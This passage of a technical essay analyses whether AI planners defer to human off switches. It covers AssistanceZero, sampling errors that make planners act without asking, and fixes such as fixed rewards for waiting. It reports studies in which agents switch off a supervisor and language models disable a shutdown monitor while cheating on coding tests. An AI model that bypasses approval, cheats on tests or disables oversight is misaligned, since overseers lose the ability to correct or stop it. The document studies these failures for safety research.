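Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

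The assistants' performance depended on which model of human behavior they were trained with. The worst assistants were trained with two models that assumed people pursue the goal almost optimally. Those models finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning, and these models finished 40% to 44% of a house in the same time.

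These results show that an assistant can learn a useful approximate posterior over a huge number of goals. The game has no off switch and the assistant never needs approval, so the results don't show whether it would wait for permission.

### The network does the work

Removing the search during the test made no measurable difference. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the network to reproduce the search's choices, so the trained network could choose well by itself.

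If such an assistant deferred to people, it would therefore do so mainly because of its trained network. This tendency would depend on how the searches during training had valued waiting, and on whether training had included proposals and refusals. Training might reduce random sampling errors, because the network learns from a very large number of searches, but it would preserve any error those searches shared, such as a bias against asking.

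The comparison tested only a short search, however. AssistanceZero used 100 simulations per decision in training but only 20 in the test, about as many as the researchers' graphics card could run in real time. The game has over 20,000 actions, although most are invalid at any given moment, so 20 simulations can't produce choices very different from the network's own. A much longer search might still make a difference.

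The network's probabilities can keep the search from ever trying an action. When choosing what to try next, the search gives each action a bonus proportional to the probability the network assigns to it, and it gives an untried action the average value found so far. If the only options are to book a hotel or to ask Alice, and the network gives asking a probability of *q*, the search first tries asking after about 1/*q* simulations. It therefore never tries asking if *q* is below about 5% with 20 simulations, or below about 1% with 100. This calculation ignores the random noise that the method adds to the network's probabilities to encourage exploration.

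A short search therefore can't correct a network that has learned not to ask. The scores in the table wouldn't reveal this problem either, because they average over a whole house, and a decision about shutdown might come up only once.

### What a simulated "yes" is worth

A planner that treats approval and reward as unrelated undervalues asking. In the second hotel example, the planner should value the booking at 45 rather than 40 after a simulated "yes".

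AssistanceZero's basic formula avoids this error by estimating the reward from the network's prediction after the simulated human action. If the network has learned to predict Alice's replies and what they imply, the planner assigns the correct value to asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a second formula, which makes the estimates less noisy in games like Minecraft. It still uses the later prediction for the reward from the human's action, but it uses the prediction from before the human acted for the reward from the assistant's action. The two formulas agree on average in Minecraft because the reward there is the sum of a part that depends only on the human's action and a part that depends only on the assistant's.

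The reward in the off-switch game doesn't split this way, because a proposed booking yields U only if Alice allows it. If a programmer reused the second formula and counted the booking as the assistant's own action, the planner would calculate the value of asking as 36 instead of 40.5 and book without asking. The formula is correct in the game it was written for, but using it here would cause the loss of correlation described earlier.

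The programmer could avoid the error by having Alice answer one step before the booking takes effect. Both formulas would then use a prediction that already includes her answer. But AssistanceZero discounts rewards by 5% per step, and as with DESPOT, a one-step delay at that rate would make booking at once look better. An off switch added to this system would need the first formula, with the answer and the booking either in the same step or in steps with no discount between them.

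### Learning from corrections

AssistanceZero learned to generalize from corrections without any special training for it. In one example, it built the walls of a house too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others. Participants noticed and liked this behavior, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how often it happened or how often the assistant missed a correction.

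This is evidence that the network updates its posterior sensibly when people object, which an agent needs to do to treat a press of the off switch as information. The assistant had already built the walls without asking, though, so the result isn't evidence of deference.

The Minecraft game also gives the assistant little reason to ask first. Placing a wrong block loses 1 point and removing it earns the point back, so with a 5% discount per step, a mistake that someone fixes on the next step loses only 0.05 points and a turn. Off switches matter most for mistakes that, unlike these, nobody can undo.

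In one of the PPO experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPO a clearer signal by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions instead of for everything the pair achieved. The shared reward is 1 for a correct block whoever places it, but the altered reward gives the assistant nothing for a block that the person places. The researchers point out that training with the altered reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from acting and doing the work itself. An assistant that kept people from building would also keep them from correcting it. The researchers raise this as a possibility and don't report seeing it happen.

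### Knowing when to ask

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explains the advantages of assistance models that earlier researchers had proposed. It compares assistance with a two-stage design in which one module learns what people want and a second acts on the result. In an interview on the TalkRL podcast, Shah illustrates the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at work. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can make the crust, wait until she comes home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. The two-stage robot can't make this plan, because it has to finish learning before it starts to act.

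Shah describes two other advantages of assistance over reward learning. An assistive robot asks only questions that affect what it is likely to do, and it can learn from what Alice does while it is helping her. These advantages disappear if the robot has to do all its communicating before it acts, because assistance is then equivalent to reward learning. Shah also says that the paper is about agents that plan optimally, and leaves aside how to build them in practice. The pie example therefore shows why an ideal planner would ask questions, but it doesn't show whether an approximate planner asks them too.

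*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) compares an approximate planner with an exact one. In its model, one busy person supervises several AI agents, each of which lacks a piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. Exact planning becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the approximate planner combines exact solutions for one and two tasks at a time. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

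Experiments also show that an agent's uncertainty alone doesn't determine when it should ask a human. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. So if one agent asks more often than another in a test of deference, the reason may only be that it loses less by waiting.

People in this model always answer correctly, and their answers supply missing facts instead of permission. We also can't tell from a small gap in cost how often the two planners ask at the same moments. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses a measure with the same limitation for assistants that interact with a person repeatedly. The measure, "assistance regret", is the total reward that the pair loses compared with the best joint strategy in hindsight.

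Robots can also get information without asking for it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a cooking robot that starts with steps common to most recipes, which leaves the person to do the steps that reveal the dish. In one demonstration, with a researcher as the cook, the robot took one extra step and was certain of the recipe by step 10. A comparison method that acted on uncertain guesses took ten extra steps and poured tomato into the wrong container. The robot in *IG-MCTS* (2025) uses tree search to decide what to tell a human guide in a maze, and when. Both robots manage the flow of information, but the person cannot veto their next action.

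### Tests that include an off switch

The closest measurement comes from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which simulates an agent (the "child") and a supervisor (the "mother") who can interrupt the agent's reward. The agent also earns a care reward by serving the mother's requests. It can switch her off in one step, and after that nothing interrupts its own reward.

According to the paper's calculation, the agent gains by switching her off when the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times its own reward. When the researchers set the agent's own reward to 6, all five training runs in each "STOP" condition produced agents that frequently switched her off. In the "correction" conditions, the rate of switching her off rounded to zero.

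This experiment shows that researchers can measure tampering with a supervisor directly and compare it with a calculated threshold. But the agent's reason to keep the mother on is a reward for care that the designers built in. The experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty about what she wants would have the same effect, or whether sampling would weaken that effect.

Researchers have also tested shutdown in language models. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), for example, a model chooses between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented scenarios. The paper cautions that choosing "KEEP" doesn't show that a model has a motive to preserve itself. Such tests don't isolate the effect of planning with samples from a posterior over rewards. Experiments on assistance planners do involve uncertainty about the reward, but neither the kitchen tasks of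 Malik and colleagues nor the block task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac includes an off switch.

### A direct test

A direct test could start with the hotel game, which is small enough to solve exactly. Researchers would give each planner the correct posterior and an accurate model of Alice, run it many times, and record whether it books, asks or switches itself off. The main measurement would be the *bypass rate*, the share of runs in which it books without asking. Three cases would cover different margins and error rates:

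- **Clear case:** U runs from −40 to 60 and Alice errs 1% of the time. Asking is better by 7.74.
- **Close case:** U runs from −10 to 90 and Alice never errs. Asking is better by 0.5.
- **Control:** U runs from −10 to 90 and Alice errs 5% of the time. Booking is better by 1.55, so the planner should bypass her.

The bypass rates in the table are calculated from each method's definition, not measured in experiments. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for 100 simulations of each option and the second is for 10,000. Ties count as asking.

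| Planner | Clear case | Close case | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Separate draws for each option | 1%, then 0% | 45%, then 11% | 65%, then 100% |
| Same draws for both options | 0% | 0% | 94%, then 100% |
| Average reward | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Posterior sampling | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| Approval rate times average reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test needs a human who makes mistakes, as the close case shows. When Alice is perfectly reliable, planning on the average reward and posterior sampling both produce ties, so a tie rule that favors asking would make these planners look fully deferential. Their failure to defer is visible in the clear case, where they book in most or all runs although asking is much better. The control would detect a planner that asks whether or not asking helps.

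Ten thousand runs per cell would measure a bypass rate near 45% to within about one percentage point. If a planner never bypassed Alice in 10,000 runs, its true bypass rate would very probably be below 0.03%.

The possible causes of bypassing predict different patterns:

- **Random sampling error.** In the clear and close cases, the bypass rate falls as the number of simulations grows, and it nearly disappears when both options use the same draws.
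- **A simulated human who is still learning to answer.** In the close case, the planner books in almost every run with 100 simulations of each option and still in roughly nine runs out of ten with 10,000. Replacing the learner with a fixed, accurate model of Alice brings the rates down to those for separate draws.
- **A planning shortcut.** The bypass rate stays the same however many simulations the planner runs.
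- **A faulty posterior.** More simulations don't help here either, but supplying the correct posterior does. In the milder allergy example, a planner that draws 200 particles from the correct posterior should level off at a bypass rate of 13%, because that is how often the set contains no allergy.

A second stage could test trained planners by adding an off switch to the Minecraft game. For example, the assistant could be allowed to permanently demolish part of a house, either at once or after giving the person a chance to refuse. If the game had only a few dozen possible houses, researchers could calculate the exact posterior and compare the network's predictions with it.

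Researchers could then run the same trained assistant with 0, 20 and 1,000 simulations per decision, and train new assistants with longer searches. If deference depends mainly on the trained network, changing the search should have little effect at test time and more effect during training. If assistants bypass people because their searches are too short, using 1,000 simulations at test time should reduce the bypass rate. Researchers could also train one assistant with each reward formula. The assistant whose formula ignores the person's reply when valuing the demolition should bypass people more often.

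The records should show separately whether the assistant asks, whether it stops after a refusal, and whether it disables the switch when it has the chance. An experiment with an automatic switch would test only the first and third. To test the second as well, the experiment would have to let the assistant process the refusal and stop itself.

To run a version with real people, researchers would first need to estimate how often those people approve or refuse by mistake. In the second hotel example, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.2%. To be 95% confident that someone errs less often than that, researchers would need about 250 answers in a row without a mistake. The human data behind AssistanceZero come from 18 building sessions with five people, none of whom could approve or veto anything.

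## Can deference be made to survive planning error?

Changes to the planner can prevent most of the wrong decisions that sampling causes, but they don't help if the posterior is wrong. A separate reward for waiting can work even then, because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the human's wishes. However, it also makes the agent wait when asking does no good.

As before, the figures for Rob are calculations.

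### Changing the planner

The two easiest repairs are to evaluate every option on the same samples and to break ties in favor of asking. Together they make Rob ask every time in the second hotel example, as long as Alice is reliable and asking carries no penalty.

Published planners break ties differently. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks only if asking looks strictly better, so it acts when the two options tie. Wang and colleagues' planner, which schedules questions from several agents to one person, breaks ties in favor of plans in which the person answers a question now. They show that postponing questions at ties can raise the total cost to close to 1.618 times the optimum, because questions pile up until the person can't keep up.

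A tie rule does little if Rob simulates each option separately, because the two averages are almost never equal. He could instead book only when booking leads by more than chance would plausibly produce. To keep the chance of booking when it is no better than asking to at most 5%, he needs a lead of more than 1.645 standard errors. With 100 simulations of each option, the standard error is about 4, so booking has to look at least 6.6 better than asking.

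| Rule | Simulations of each option | Books when asking is better by 0.5 | Books when booking is better by 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average wins | 100 | 45% | 65% |
| 5% bound | 100 | 4% | 10% |
| Higher average wins | 10,000 | 11% | 100% |
| 5% bound | 10,000 | 0.2% | 98% |

The bound keeps wrong bookings to about 5% however small the margin is, which no fixed number of simulations can do alone. The last column shows the drawback. If Alice errs 5% of the time, Rob should book, but with 100 simulations he nearly always asks. This loses about 1.4 per decision, compared with 0.5 without the bound.

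The bound also helps when the options share draws and Alice makes mistakes. If she errs 1% of the time and the options share 100 draws, the bound cuts wrong bookings from more than a third of runs to less than 1%.

Rob needs a stricter bound if he has many options or decides repeatedly. With ten hotels and 100 separate simulations of each option, at least one hotel passes the 5% bound by luck about 20% of the time. Testing each hotel at 0.5% instead reduces this to below 4%.

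A bound that Rob estimates from his own samples can fail when disasters are rare. In the severe allergy example, booking is worth −80,000 one time in a thousand and 40 otherwise. Suppose asking has a penalty of 0.01. In 37% of runs, 1,000 shared draws contain no allergy, so booking beats asking by exactly 0.01 on every draw. The estimated standard error is then zero, and Rob books with apparent certainty. He could instead use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to get a bound from the full range of possible rewards. Booking would then have to look about 3,100 better than asking before Rob would book, so he would always ask.

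None of these repairs helps when the posterior is wrong, because they only bring Rob closer to what an exact planner with the same posterior would do. In the milder allergy example, if none of his 200 particles has the allergy, booking looks better by 0.4. With 1,000 shared draws from those particles, booking passes the 5% bound in more than 99% of runs. The bound can't correct a planning shortcut either. A planner that uses the average reward still books, because it has no sampling error for the bound to allow for.

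### A separate reward for waiting

Nayebi has the agent maximize a weighted sum of five utilities, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for any change in how likely the off switch is to work.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing how achievable a list of other objectives is.
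5. **Task:** the ordinary reward, limited to between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ have to decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

For the proof to work, *c*, which Nayebi writes as c_min, must be the mildest nonzero low-impact penalty. The second weight doesn't appear in these conditions because, in this one-round game, an agent that waits also leaves the switch alone.

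The first condition comes from comparing an agent that acts at once with one that waits. Waiting raises the deference term by 2α₁. In the worst case, the agent that waits also tells a lie, incurs the full impact penalty and gets the worst task reward instead of the best. Waiting therefore gains at least

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅,

which the first condition makes positive. Similar comparisons give a gain of at least Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for replacing a lie with the truth, and Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅ for avoiding an impact penalty. An exact planner therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact.

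For an approximate planner, Nayebi proves that

Pr(failure) ≤ C · (planning error + 4 × model error), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

The agent fails if it lies, incurs an impact penalty or doesn't wait. The planning error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and the model error is the largest error in the agent's learned version of the total utility. The factor of 4 is loose, and the same argument works with a factor of 2 if the planning error measures the shortfall under the learned utilities.

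Suppose the weights are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, with B = 1 and *c* = −1. Then Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 1.3, Δ₃ is 0.3, and C is about 4.9. With a planning error of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 4.9%. Adding a model error of 0.01 raises this bound to 24%, mostly because Δ₃ is small. With the planning error alone, the chance of failing to wait is at most 0.01/1.3, or 0.8%.

The bound in the off-switch game had the same form, ε/Δ, but that Δ came from the agent's uncertainty and shrank as the agent learned. Δ₁ depends only on B and the weights that designers choose, so it stays at 1.3 however confident the agent becomes.

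This makes a large difference in the second hotel example. Dividing the rewards by 90 keeps the task reward within the limit of 1, and the truthfulness and impact terms can be left out because they are the same for both options. Every simulation of asking then scores at least 2, and every simulation of booking scores at most −1.9. Rob needs only one simulation of each option to choose correctly, compared with 35,000 for a 1% error rate before. Losing a particle, planning on the average reward or acting on a single posterior sample affects only the task term, which can change the total by at most 0.2.

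The limit on the task reward is essential because, without it, the robot could mistakenly value a harmful action above any fixed reward for waiting. In Carey's game, a sign error made the robot value a harmful action at 54.

The theorem's bound also depends on the largest error in the learned utilities across all possible situations, although Nayebi's summary refers to their mean squared error. A model that is wrong by 4 in one situation in a thousand and perfect in the rest has a mean squared error of only 0.016, but its largest error is 4, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

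### When waiting doesn't help

An agent with this objective waits whether or not the human's answer is useful. Rob still asks if Alice errs 5% of the time, and loses 1.55 on average. He loses 20 if she answers by tossing a coin, but he asks her anyway.

Deference doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives an example in which acting is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, and then takes the harmful action. To guarantee that people don't end up worse off, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops every action they expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

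The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because failing to wait now might increase later rewards. Nayebi therefore requires each Δ to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅),

where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. For the weights above, γ has to be below about 0.029. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 when *c* is −1, on the grounds that designers can raise α₄. But α₄ has to stay below the first three weights, and raising those increases the possible future rewards too. Solving all the conditions together gives a limit of 1/11. Planners often use 0.95. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

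Even when γ is low enough, the bound loosens quickly with each extra round. With the same weights and γ = 0.02, keeping the chance of failure over three rounds below 5% requires a combined error of less than two millionths.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, the agent can accept or refuse an update to its goal, including a shutdown. It scores both choices by its estimate of how well its action would turn out if it refused, then adds a small bonus for accepting. Any error in the estimate affects both scores equally, so even a tiny bonus makes accepting score higher, and no large reward is needed.

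In one experiment, language models had to cheat to pass coding tests, while a monitor threatened to shut them down if it caught them. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time under the original goal and 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal.

The cancellation doesn't extend to the agent's choice of action. The method discourages detours that stop people from sending an update, but only if those detours reduce the agent's reward. A sampled planner might misjudge a small reduction and take the detour anyway. The method also gives the agent no reason to ask before acting, because it addresses only obedience.

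### The price of human attention

People have limited time to answer questions. If each question carries a penalty, the agent should ask only when the margin for waiting exceeds that penalty. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that can ask about an unclear request. The agent estimates how much better its best action would be after hearing the answer, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks only if the result is positive.

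Because the margin shrinks as Rob becomes more confident, any fixed price eventually makes him stop asking, even if Alice never makes a mistake.

A penalty for asking still works better than a rule that asks whenever confidence is low, because it takes the stakes into account. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1. A question that raised the chance of success by five percentage points would be worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, only the medical question would be worth asking. Their penalty-based rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

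Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a similar rule with simulated users. In household tasks, their assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. They also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort, so extra computation alone may not make an agent consult people more.

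Their assistant chooses its own action after hearing the answer, which introduces another planning error. It can sample several candidate actions and take the best of them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking remains worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds a bound on this error. Suppose Rob samples actions this way in the second hotel example, and each candidate has an even chance of being within 0.1 of the best possible action. The proof then covers him if he samples eight candidates, but not if he samples seven.

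The assistant asks less when users can correct it afterwards. This is sensible in the question-answering test, where a wrong answer that the user corrects earns nothing but does no harm. The same reasoning would be dangerous for irreversible actions, unless the agent's model includes the harm done before the correction.

The right penalty for asking also depends on what else the person has to do. Wang and colleagues use separate penalties for interrupting someone, for the time the person takes to answer, and for the delay to each task. When two agents have nothing left to do but wait for the same person, sharing that person adds a penalty equal to the smaller of their delay penalties per period, divided by the chance that the person is available in any period. If each agent loses 0.3 per period and Alice is available half the time, the added penalty is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 Rob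 gains by asking in the second hotel example. An agent might therefore stop deferring because its supervisor has taken on more agents, even though its own uncertainty hasn't changed.

*The Oversight Game* models an agent that chooses whether to ask and a human who chooses whether to oversee. In its grid-world test, asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, and an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, it is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. During training, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, while the agent and the simulated human went from intervening about half the time to 28% of the time.

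Both players learned from a penalty for taking actions listed as unsafe, which protects people only from dangers that the designers listed. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting without asking can't make the human worse off. That result applies only to real gains, so it doesn't cover a planner that wrongly predicts a gain.

### Should deference come from uncertainty?

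*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarizes Stuart Russell's approach, which bases deference on the robot's uncertainty about human preferences. The main attraction of this approach is that designers don't have to define deference.

Rewarding an agent for waiting requires a correct definition of waiting, and the agent may find a way to meet the definition without giving anyone a real choice. An agent that values the information in a human's refusal has a reason to avoid anything that would destroy that information, including methods its designers never considered. It also stops asking when the human's answers are useless.

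Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. The robot then treats these apparent mistakes as a sign that people are unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer. Designers could avoid this by letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

For shutdown, however, the same paper recommends a fixed rule that gives shutdown instructions *lexical priority*, which means that no benefit to the task can outweigh them, no matter how large. This is stricter than Nayebi's finite weights and more sensitive to noise. If random error makes two options differ by 0.001 on the shutdown term, that difference decides the choice regardless of the effect on the task. Strict priority is therefore suitable for conditions the agent can check exactly, such as whether it has waited, but not for those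 it has to estimate by sampling.

The argument for a fixed reward or rule is that uncertainty gives an agent the least incentive to defer when it is confident, and people most need to stop a confident agent whose posterior is wrong. Designers might also be able to train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference in training could make it stable and self-correcting, but notes that no result settles whether this would happen.

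Designers could also combine the two approaches by keeping the agent's uncertainty and adding a moderate bonus for asking. With 100 separate simulations of each option in the second hotel example, a bonus of about 8.9 reduces wrong bookings to 1%. Rob would then tend to ask Alice even if she were wrong up to 23% of the time. A bonus of just over 0.4 would make an otherwise exact planner ask after losing the particle for the milder allergy. But Carey's faulty robot would need a bonus of more than 54 to obey a shutdown order. The bonus has to be larger than the agent's error about the reward, and designers usually don't know how large that error could be.
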